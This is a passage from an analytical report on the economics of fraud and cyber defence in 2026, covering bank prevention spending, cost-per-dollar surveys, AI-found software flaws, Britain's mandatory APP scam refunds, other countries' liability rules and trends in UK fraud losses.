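Institutions in the PYMNTS survey spent an average of $4.35 million on fraud prevention in 2026, 2.6 times the 2024 average of $1.67 million. This covers staff, software and outside services. Average fraud losses rose much less, from $1.78 million to $1.92 million, and the share of payments lost to fraud hardly changed, at about 58 cents per $10,000.

The averages hide large differences between types of institution. Neobanks are banks that operate only online.

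| | Prevention, 2025 | Prevention, 2026 | Losses, 2025 | Losses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional and community banks | $1.52 million | $1.76 million | $0.95 million | $1.05 million |
| Neobanks and fintechs | $1.75 million | $8.02 million | $0.80 million | $2.84 million |
| Large banks | Not given | Roughly unchanged | $16.78 million | $9.00 million |

Most of the past year's increase came from neobanks and fintechs, whose spending rose by 357%. But their losses per dollar of payments fell by a fifth, from 0.90 to 0.72 basis points (hundredths of a percent), according to PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026). Dividing losses by the loss rate implies that the average neobank or fintech handled about $9 billion of payments in 2025 and $39 billion in 2026. Prevention therefore cost about 20 cents per $1,000 of payments in both years.

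Neobanks grow quickly, but probably not more than fourfold in a year. It is more likely that larger neobanks answered the survey in 2026. The same calculation implies that large banks' payments grew by 70%, which is also hard to believe. With 90 respondents divided among three groups, a few big institutions can change an average a lot.

Regional and community banks probably show the trend better. Their prevention spending rose by 16% and their losses by 11%, so they spent $1.68 on prevention for every dollar lost, up from $1.60 a year earlier.

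PYMNTS calculates that institutions as a whole now spend $2.27 for every dollar lost to fraud. It describes this as the cost of stopping a dollar of fraud, but the lost dollars are fraud that was not stopped. An institution that blocks 70% of attempted fraud, as British banks do with unauthorised fraud, stops $2.33 for every dollar it loses. If it spends $2.27 per dollar lost, it spends 97 cents per dollar stopped.

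Small firms rarely have a fraud team, but some defences cost them very little. Heiding and colleagues calculated that screening emails with a top model costs $3 to $9 per 1,000. At that rate, a firm with ten employees who each receive 50 emails per working day would spend about $375 to $1,125 a year. A five-minute call to confirm a supplier's new bank details costs about $3 in staff time at the average American wage. The larger expense is getting someone to set up the screening and making sure that staff always make the call.

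### The claim that each dollar of fraud costs $5.47

In October 2026 LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, reported that every dollar of fraud costs American financial firms $5.47. News coverage compared this with $4.00 in 2021 and linked the rise to AI.

The figure comes from a survey of fraud executives. It adds other costs to the money stolen, including labour, investigation, legal fees, processing fees and outside help with recovering money, as LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2022) explains. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *2023 LexisNexis True Cost of Fraud Study* (2023) also lists fines. If L is the amount stolen and A is everything else, the cost per dollar of fraud is

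1 + A/L.

A figure of $5.47 therefore means $4.47 of other costs for each dollar stolen.

| Survey year | Cost per $1 of fraud, US financial services |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.64 |
| 2021 | $4.00 |
| 2022 | $4.23 |
| 2025 | $5.75 |
| 2026 | $5.47 |

The cost per dollar was 5% lower in 2026 than in 2025, although Randall writes that the bill for fraud has never been higher. The fall may be due to chance, since the number of American respondents dropped from 423 to 251. The earlier rise started before criminals had good LLMs. The cost rose by nearly 8% a year between 2020 and the 2022 survey, which executives answered between May and July, months before ChatGPT came out. From 2022 to 2026 it rose by just under 7% a year.

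LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *2017 True Cost of Fraud Study* (2017) reported an even lower figure, between $2.48 and $2.82, though that range also covered retailers, whose costs differ from those of banks.

Respondents may not know their own costs very well. In the 2025 survey, only 45% of institutions tracked fraud by both payment method and transaction channel. A respondent who doesn't know how much her bank loses through its app will struggle to estimate what each dollar lost to fraud costs the bank.

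A bank can't use the average cost per dollar of fraud to work out what one more dollar of fraud would cost, even if that average is accurate, because some of its expenses stay the same when fraud rises. Suppose a bank loses $10 million to fraud and has $44.7 million of other fraud-related costs, for an average of $5.47 per dollar lost. Of those other costs, $30 million goes to fixed expenses, such as software licences and a permanent fraud team, and the rest rises in proportion to losses. One more dollar of fraud then costs the bank $2.47, less than half the average.

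| | Losses | Other costs | Average cost per $1 of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses halve | $5 million | $37.4 million | $8.47 |
| Starting point | $10 million | $44.7 million | $5.47 |
| Losses double | $20 million | $59.4 million | $3.97 |

If fraud losses halve, the bank saves $12.4 million in total, but its average cost per dollar of fraud is much higher. A rise in this average can therefore mean that defences are working, that they are getting more expensive, or both.

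LexisNexis has a commercial interest in these results because it sells fraud detection and identity checks. An industry index named it a top vendor for consumer payment fraud in banking, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026). On the web page for its latest survey, *LexisNexis True Cost of Fraud Study 2026 North America* (2026), the company recommends "layered" defences, stronger identity intelligence and more automation, citing its finding that 89% of mainly automated firms rated their fraud programmes as effective, against 61% of mainly manual ones. The firms rated themselves, and those that have just bought expensive systems have a reason to rate them highly.

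In the PYMNTS survey, by contrast, average losses and prevention costs add up to $3.27 per dollar lost in 2026, up from $1.94 in 2024. The two surveys define costs differently and asked different firms, so their figures are not directly comparable. LexisNexis found that merchants' cost per dollar of fraud loss rose from $4.61 in 2025 to $5.13 in 2026, according to Digital Transactions' *Fraud Costs $5.13 for Every $1 in Loss, LexisNexis Risk Solutions Finds* (2026).

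### Software flaws and the cost of fixing them

AI has had a clearer effect on cybersecurity costs. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled.

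Most of these flaws were already in the software, and fixing them makes it safer, but it is difficult for firms to fix so many at once. PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026) points out that AI can quickly scan a bank's systems for weaknesses, but the bank must then confirm that each flaw is real, test a fix, install it without interrupting service, and show regulators that it handled the flaw properly. A large bank may have to do this for old core banking software, cloud systems, payment connections and suppliers' tools.

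Suppose 2% of recorded flaws affect software that a bank uses, and fixing each one takes an engineer ten hours at $62 an hour, the rate implied by the estimate for building phishing software. If 50,000 flaws are recorded in a year, the bank spends $620,000 fixing 1,000 of them. If 100,000 are recorded, it spends $1.24 million fixing 2,000. If it knew which 1.4% of those 2,000 attackers would exploit, it could fix just those 28 for about $17,000. It can't know this, so it has to fix the flaws that look most dangerous and accept some risk from the rest.

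Having to respond quickly adds to the cost of defence. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, and many people feared that attackers using AI would break in before the fixes were in place. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

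A company would normally test such a fix before installing it. But attackers were perhaps hours away, so it had to either install a barely tested fix, which might break the site, or restrict access until the tests were done. Either way, its engineers had to drop other work. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. For most firms, the main cost was probably the response itself. Some of that work may have been unnecessary, but responding quickly may also have prevented more break-ins.

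Regulators expect more emergencies of this kind. In May the Bank of Japan and Japan's financial regulator warned that AI could increase the number of fixes needed in a short period, and said firms should generally start strengthening their defences within about a month, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026). Japanese banks have considered shutting down services as a precaution. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, lists a "collapse of defensive time buffers" among the effects of the most advanced AI models.

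Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders but that the costs "are asymmetric and may favour attackers". One reason is that an attacker needs only one flaw that a bank has not fixed. The title refers to Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly exposed thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems after its release in April 2026.

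Estimates of world security spending typically add up sales of products and services, so they leave out much of the time that a firm's own engineers spend on emergencies like the one with PHP. They also rise when sellers raise prices, even if nobody is better protected.

The price of cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as hacking, depends on competition among insurers as well as the risk of a claim. It can also fall because insurers require customers to install security fixes faster, which means those customers spend more on engineers. The price is not a good measure of scam losses, because a policy may limit or exclude cover for payments that a deceived employee made willingly.

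### The rush to replace encryption

Banks also face a large one-off bill for replacing the encryption that protects payments and customer data. Regulators had already given them until 2031 for the most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest, to adopt encryption that can withstand future quantum computers. Around the start of December 2026, America's National Security Agency said that new discoveries announced by technology companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority told lawmakers that a risk once expected from quantum computing might now come from advanced AI.

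BCG estimates that a rushed upgrade would cost the world's banks $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly one (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*). Banks would have had to spend the $12 billion anyway, so AI would add $13 billion and make them spend the full amount sooner. The added $13 billion is about what Bank of America alone spends on technology in a year, but not every bank has a budget that large.

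董 reports that, according to the European Banking Authority, only 8% of EU banks had a plan for the change, and that Hong Kong's regulator rated its banks' preparedness at an average of 2.3 out of 10.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

The best available estimates of AI's share of fraud losses are based on firms' opinions. American firms in the 2026 LexisNexis survey thought criminals had used AI in about 19% of fraud losses, and Canadian firms thought 25%. Both estimates are much higher than the FBI's 4.3%, but they have the same weakness, because banks also often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

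If banks divided their prevention spending in proportion to losses, 19% of the average budget in the PYMNTS survey, or about $830,000, would go towards fraud that uses AI. Even if all of that were new since 2024, it would account for less than a third of the budget's increase. The true share could be higher, because banks may be spending now on attacks they expect later. It could also be much lower, because using AI in a fraud doesn't necessarily make it more expensive to stop.

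Scams made up 22.4% of the money lost to fraud in the PYMNTS survey, nearly double their share a year earlier. The increase is consistent with a rise in AI-assisted deception, but scams' share could also have risen without any growth in scam losses, because the share lost to forgery and counterfeiting fell by 66%.

Technology budgets are a poor guide to defence costs, partly because banks also buy AI to save money. Bank of America's spending on new technology grew by 44% over a decade, or less than 4% a year, to $4 billion in 2025 (Kell, 2025, *Bank of America prioritizes bigger AI initiatives*). The bank planned to spend 10% more on technology development in 2026 (Business Insider, *Bank of America Is Upping Its Tech Budget*). JPMorgan's total technology budget also rose by about 10%, and the company says AI saves it $2 billion a year on a $2 billion investment (EMARKETER, *Jamie Dimon addresses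 AI as banks fall victim to scare trade*).

The case for blaming AI for banks' defence costs is strongest in cybersecurity, because AI tools found many of the flaws that banks now have to fix. At an event in November, Dimon compared paying AI companies for protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Executives at two other large banks told the Financial Times that they shared his resentment. An executive at a large American bank expected system upgrades to cost more than the bank would save through AI, but the published accounts give no figures. As customers of the AI companies, banks have an interest in complaining about the price.

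One bank's chief executive said the bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except fixing the flaws that the most advanced models had exposed, according to Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026). If cheaper models become good enough for that work too, banks will pay less for each flaw they find. But attackers will be able to use the same models to look for flaws, which will leave banks even less time to install the fixes.

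## Who bears the loss and who has reason to prevent it

A bank has more reason to spend money on stopping scams if it has to cover the losses. If Helen has to bear her £20,000 loss herself, her bank gains little by phoning her, except perhaps keeping her as a customer. If the bank has to refund her, the same call could save it thousands of pounds.

### How much a firm should spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the best-known model of how much a firm should spend on protecting itself. Gordon and Loeb wrote about computer security but noted that the model could apply to other assets.

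Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on defence, and S the lower chance after it spends an extra amount z. L is the damage from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The expected loss without extra spending is then vL, and the net benefit of spending z is

(v − S) × L − z.

The firm should keep spending until another pound prevents only a pound of expected loss. In the model, each extra pound prevents less loss than the one before. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas for S, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss (vL/e, where e is about 2.718).

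Suppose criminals are certain to attack a firm this year and have a 10% chance of taking £5 million. The expected loss is £500,000, so the firm should spend no more than about £184,000, and the best amount may be much lower. The table uses the simplest version of the model, S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. It assumes that spending £125,000 would halve the criminals' chance of success.

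| | v | Ceiling | Best spending | Chance of success after spending | Expected loss after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | £184,000 | £125,000 | 5.0% | £250,000 |
| AI doubles v | 20% | £368,000 | £229,000 | 7.1% | £354,000 |
| AI doubles both v and α | 20% | £368,000 | £188,000 | 5.0% | £250,000 |
| Firm bears half the loss | 10% | £92,000 | £52,000 | 7.1% | £354,000, half of it borne by others |

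If AI doubles v, the ceiling also doubles. The firm should spend 83% more, but its expected loss still rises by 41%, because preventing that increase would cost more than it saves. If AI also doubles the effectiveness of defence, the firm can bring the fraud's chance of success back to 5%, but it must spend 50% more than it did before either change.

A higher v can also make defence not worth buying. In the second family of formulas, protection becomes extremely expensive when nearly every attack succeeds. With Gordon and Loeb's example values, where $400,000 is at stake, doubling v from 35% to 70% reduces the best amount to spend from about $37,000 to nothing. If scammers became so persuasive that almost every victim ignored a bank's warnings, the bank might do better to spend the money on finding mule accounts instead.

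According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to many other formulas for S, but other researchers have found cases where it fails. The original proof assumes that the firm can buy protection in small amounts, with no fixed costs, and cares only about its average loss. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £5 million should spend more.

The limit is also a share of what the firm would lose without the spending, not of its actual losses. The regional banks in the PYMNTS survey spent $1.68 on prevention for every dollar lost. That would still be within the limit if prevention stopped at least 78% of the fraud they would otherwise have suffered.

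### When other people bear the loss

The model calculates the best spending for the firm, counting only the firm's own losses. In the last row of the table, the firm bears half of the £5 million loss and spends £52,000, although £125,000 would be best for everyone overall. If it bore none of the loss, it would spend nothing. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds other people's losses to the firm's own to calculate what society should spend.

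A large company such as Arup bears most of its own loss when an employee pays a scammer, so it already has a strong reason to check unusual payments. The money that scammers take through banks, however, usually belongs to the banks' customers. The victim may not even be a customer of the bank that holds the mule account. Without a refund rule, that bank can save money by checking new accounts less carefully, while other banks' customers bear the losses.

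### Britain's mandatory refunds

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending firm can deduct an excess of up to £100, and can refuse a refund if the customer was not careful enough, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

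If Helen qualifies and her bank deducts the full excess, she gets back £19,900, and her bank and the gang's bank pay £9,950 each. But she has to report the scam within 13 months of paying, and many victims of investment scams take longer than that to realise what has happened. The rule also excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so Helen would have no right to a refund under it if "Daniel" had persuaded her to buy bitcoin first.

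The largest change was for receiving firms, which previously paid almost nothing. Many sending banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics reports that firms in the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most others refunded 17%. A bank in the code therefore bore about 68p of each pound its customers lost, and now bears at most 50p of each pound the rule covers. It may have slightly less direct reason to stop outgoing scams, but it has much more reason to close mule accounts.

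Splitting fraud losses equally between the two banks gives both a reason to prevent fraud, but not a strong enough one, because each bank pays the full cost of its own checks and saves only half of the losses those checks prevent. Making one bank bear the whole loss would give that bank enough reason to act, but would leave the other with none.

Banks have paid most of the claims that qualify. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they refunded £316 million, or 88% of losses within the scope of the rule, in the 18 months to March 2026, and 89% in the latest quarter. The regulator put the share at 97% in its announcement of the Frontier Economics evaluation. The losses used to calculate the 88% include some money that firms do not have to refund, such as amounts above the cap, which may explain part of the gap.

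Many losses fall outside the rule. UK Finance counted refunds of £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of all APP losses, including losses by businesses and on payments abroad. That left about £222 million unrefunded. A victim's chance of a refund also depends on her bank. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, while others rejected none for that reason.

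The exclusions give criminals a reason to change how victims pay. Losses to international APP scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics could not establish how much of these increases the rule caused, and cryptocurrency losses were already rising before the regulator finalised it.

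These shifts affect whether the rule is worth its cost. Frontier Economics estimated that scam losses on Faster Payments fell by £73 million a year, while firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million on prevention, claims and paperwork, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This excludes refunds, which only move losses from customers to banks. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, and scams not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

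Frontier Economics thinks the true result is probably positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but the evaluation could not measure how much fraud there would have been. It concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall, but the regulator announced the fall as an effect of the policy without that qualification.

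Banks can pass some of these costs on to customers through higher charges or lower interest. For most firms in the evaluation, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6%. Smaller firms may therefore find the rule harder to afford, even if it gives them good reason to improve.

### Careless customers and false claims

An old objection to refunds is that customers who expect their money back will take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. A related worry is that people will send money to an accomplice, claim to be victims and collect a refund.

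The regulator reports no sign that customers have become significantly less careful. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. But these low rates are weak evidence that customers are careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless.

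In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, and only half of APP scam victims sought a refund. With awareness this low, the rule cannot have made most consumers much more careless. They may become more careless as more of them learn about it, so the first-year results do not settle whether the rule encourages carelessness.

The number of scam payments fell at first, then rose in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as sales of goods that never arrive. Customers may have been taking more chances with small purchases. Frontier Economics also found some evidence that criminals were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one, which would raise the count even if customers behaved the same way.

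The £100 excess gives customers some reason to be careful with small payments. The average purchase scam in 2025 cost about £670, so a victim who pays the full excess bears 15% of the loss. Helen would bear only 0.5% of hers. A percentage excess would give her more reason to be careful, but it would also cost her far more after a scam that had completely deceived her. A refund also does not undo all the harm. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

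Confirmed false claims are rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value and 0.2% by number because the customer was pretending to be a victim. A few firms suspected that such claims had risen but could not prove it. If the true share were ten times higher, false claims would cost roughly £12 million a year at the current level of refunds, far too little to account for most of what banks pay.

AI could make false refund claims harder to spot. A bank may ask for the messages between the customer and the scammer, and an LLM can now fabricate weeks of messages in minutes. The receiving bank may have better evidence because it can look for links between the supposed victim and the owner of the account that received the money. It also has a reason to look, since it pays half of the refund.

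### How other countries divide the loss

Britain's rule is unusually generous to people who make a payment themselves.

| | Who bears the loss if the customer makes the payment | What phone companies and platforms owe |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving firms, up to £85,000, with exceptions | No share of the refund |
| EU, not yet in force | The bank if the scammer posed as that bank, otherwise usually the customer | Platforms repay banks if they ignore a report of fraudulent content |
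| Singapore | Usually the customer | Phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they fail in their duties |
| Australia | The customer, unless a firm failed in its duties | The same kind of liability as banks, once the government designates their sector |
| United States | Usually the customer | No share under the federal payment rules |

The EU has nearly finished its new Payment Services Regulation. Member states' governments adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, which will probably not be before autumn 2028.

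Under the agreed text, a bank must refund the full amount if a scammer posed as that bank using its name, number or email address. The customer has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it can refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The rule does not cover scammers who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers, so it would not help Helen or a grandmother deceived by a cloned voice.

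A rule that bases liability on whom the scammer impersonated gives EU banks a strong reason to stop criminals from faking banks' phone numbers, but much less reason to question a payment to a gold fund. Scammers who use AI can easily switch characters, so the rule may push them towards the ones it leaves out. However, they choose a story mainly for what it earns, not for who will bear the loss.

EU law already protects victims of unauthorised fraud more strongly. In October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a Polish woman who had entered her bank login on a fake site and lost about €700. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove the negligence. The customer therefore has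 her money back during the dispute, and the bank has to decide whether €700 is worth pursuing.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing that leads to unauthorised payments. A bank that fails in one of its listed duties, such as sending transaction alerts, bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed to filter scam texts properly, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes scams in which the victim makes the payment.

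Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires firms in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. It is aimed at banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that failed to take those steps, but they have no automatic right to a refund. Helen would have to complain and show that her bank or another firm should have done more.

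In the United States, federal protection against unauthorised transfers does not cover a customer who sends the money herself. She generally has no federal right to a refund, so her bank has less financial reason to stop the payment than a British bank would.

A rule based on fault, as in Singapore and Australia, rewards firms for meeting a standard. Once a bank has met it, the bank saves little by preventing further losses. Under the British rule, a bank saves money with any check that costs less than the refunds it avoids, even one that no regulator has thought of. This difference matters more if AI lets scammers change their methods quickly, because a list of duties can go out of date. But a fault rule can cover phone companies and platforms without making them pay for scams they could not have stopped.

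### Should platforms and phone companies pay?

UK Finance says that 66% of APP cases in 2025 started online and another 17% through phone networks. It wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention, online marketplaces to verify their sellers, and the communications regulator Ofcom to impose stronger duties on high-risk platforms. Ruth Ray, UK Finance's managing director of economic crime, said that platforms were "financially benefiting from fraudulent advertising", according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*.

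The 66% figure exaggerates the share of losses that began online. Online cases accounted for only 32% of losses, averaging about £1,100 each, while cases that began through phone networks accounted for 28%, averaging about £3,800 each. For nearly a quarter of the money lost, nobody recorded where the scam began. UK Finance also represents the banks, which would save money if others covered the losses.

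The banks still have a good argument for sharing the cost with platforms, because they pay for scams they see only at the last stage. If platforms had paid half of the refunds on online cases in 2025, their bill would have been about £57 million, assuming banks refunded these cases at the average rate. That is not much for the largest technology companies, but it would give them a financial reason, which they now lack, to remove scams.

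A platform can currently earn money from scams. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, including medical products. Another document put annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion.

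The documents also describe limits on Meta's enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their advertisements. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action costing Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk.

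Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. He added that tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

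The 95% threshold is much stricter than the standard banks use to question a payment. In the Pay.UK trial described earlier, only about 17% of the software's alerts were right. A permanent ban harms an honest business more than a delayed payment does, so a platform should want more certainty before banning anyone. But it could also do what banks do and hold an advertisement while it checks who is paying for it.

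Meta's experience with advertisers from China suggests that a platform can substantially reduce scam advertising when it tries. In a second article, Reuters reported that scams and other banned content had accounted for 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue, and that a special team cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

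The EU's new rules would make platforms liable to banks that have refunded a customer, but only if someone had told the platform about the fraudulent content and the platform failed to remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This protects platforms from paying for scams they did not know about, but it also gives them little financial reason to look for them. A scammer with an image generator can replace a deleted advertisement within minutes, and if each new version needs a new report, that version can reach victims before the platform becomes liable.

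## Whether defence has kept pace

People can mean four things when they say defence has kept pace with fraud: total losses have stopped rising, losses have stopped rising as a share of payments, banks still block the same share of attempted fraud, or banks can still afford the cost of defending each payment. Defence can keep pace by one of these measures and fall behind by another. Suppose a bank handles 100 million payments worth £10 billion in year 1, when criminals attempt £30 million of fraud and the bank spends £10 million on defence. By year 5, payments and attempted fraud have both doubled, and the bank's defence spending has tripled to £30 million.

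| Measure | Year 1 | Year 5 | Has defence kept pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses | £10 million | £15 million | No |
| Losses per £100 of payments | 10p | 7.5p | Yes |
| Share of attempted fraud blocked | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Defence cost per payment | 10p | 15p | Only if the bank can afford 15p |

Customers care most about losses per £100 because these reflect their risk on the next payment, while police care more about the total that gangs take in. The official totals for Britain, Australia and Singapore do not separate fraud that uses AI from other fraud, so they measure defence against fraud as a whole.

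### British losses since 2020

The first four columns of figures come from UK Finance. The last two cover only card fraud, and the blocked share is the fraud that banks prevented divided by all attempted fraud.

| Year | Unauthorised losses | APP losses | Total | Cases | Card fraud blocked | Card fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £784m | £421m | £1,205m | 3.07m | 63% | 7.6p |
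| 2021 | £730m | £583m | £1,314m | 3.11m | 65% | 6.3p |
| 2022 | £727m | £485m | £1,212m | 2.99m | 64% | 6.0p |
| 2023 | £709m | £460m | £1,168m | 2.97m | 65% | 5.8p |
| 2024 | £744m | £484m | £1,228m | 3.68m | 67% | 6.0p |
| 2025 | £703m | £576m | £1,280m | 4.06m | 69% | 5.7p |

Total losses rose by 4% in 2025, the second yearly rise in a row, and the number of cases reached a record. Losses were 3% below their 2021 peak, and further below it after adjusting for inflation. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%, while those from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19%.

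Card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Criminals took almost as much from cards in 2025 as in 2016, but card spending had grown by about 40%.

Banks also blocked a larger share of unauthorised fraud, about 70% of the value attempted in 2025 compared with 67% in 2024. Cheques account for a little of the improvement, because banks stopped twice as much cheque fraud by value, £107 million. Without cheques, the share still rose from about 66% to 69%. Criminals attempted £355 million more card fraud in 2025 than in 2023, and banks blocked all but £44 million of the increase. These figures depend on banks' own judgement of which declined payments were fraudulent, and a thief who tries the same card in three shops may add to the total three times.

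Total losses rose by 8% to £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, Business Quarter reports. APP losses rose by 22% to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million. Unauthorised cases fell by 17% to 1.64 million, which brought total cases down to about 1.78 million. Banks blocked £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, again about 70% of the amount attempted.

The 8% rise is measured against a revised figure for the first half of 2025. *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025), an announcement from the banks' public awareness campaign, Take Five, put losses for that period at £629.3 million. Losses rose by only 5% from that figure, so UK Finance must since have lowered it to about £611 million. UK Finance may revise the 2026 figures too.

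According to the same announcement, banks had blocked £870 million in the first half of 2025, so the amount blocked fell by about 7% in a year. It fell because criminals attempted less unauthorised fraud, while the share blocked stayed the same. Better card security may have discouraged them, or they may have moved to scams that trick the victim into paying.

Another British count rose over the same months. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. Both counts can be right, because UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money, and a criminal who opens an account in another person's name may not have stolen anything yet. The rise in identity fraud could mean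 that gangs are preparing more accounts to receive stolen money.

British banks do not publish their total spending on fraud defence, so the cost per payment is the hardest of the four measures to check. The extra spending that Frontier Economics attributes to the refund rule comes to less than half a penny per payment on Pay.UK's systems. That figure excludes banks' other spending on fraud defence, and it would be higher for Faster Payments alone. The American neobanks surveyed by PYMNTS spent about the same per dollar of payments in 2026 as in 2025. Neither result suggests that defence is becoming unaffordable on average, but the cost per payment could be much higher for a small firm.

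### The fraud missing from the blocked share

The 70p figure leaves out APP fraud, which is the kind that grew. Blocked scams are hard to count because when a customer cancels a transfer after reading a warning, the bank often can't tell whether she avoided a scam or just lost patience.

Even if banks stopped no APP fraud, they blocked 57% of all attempted payment fraud in 2025, with APP losses included in the total. This minimum fell from about 58% in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. The true share is higher and may not have fallen, since banks may have stopped more scams than before. But a bank that reports a steady 70% could be stopping a shrinking share of all the fraud its customers face.

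Data from BioCatch suggest the opposite. In the foreword to the UK Finance report, it says scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. APP cases across the industry rose by only 7%. If both figures are right and the nine institutions are typical, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. However, BioCatch can count only the attempts its software recognises, so better software or a broader definition would also raise its count.

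The growth in APP losses seems to contradict the 21% fall that Frontier Economics found on Faster Payments, but part of the difference comes from timing. Frontier Economics left out losses that victims reported after more than six months, while UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which for an investment scam may be years after the first payment. Some losses recorded in 2025 therefore reflect the defences of 2023 or 2024.

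The two also cover different payments. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp increases in APP fraud through international transfers and transfers between accounts at the same bank, neither of which the refund rule covers. Defence may have improved for the payments the rule covers while criminals moved to others.

APP losses have probably risen as a share of payments since 2024. The share would have stayed constant only if the value of payments had grown by 19% in 2025 and by 22% in the year to mid-2026, which is unlikely. The share may not have risen over a longer period, because APP losses grew by only about 6.5% a year between 2020 and 2025.

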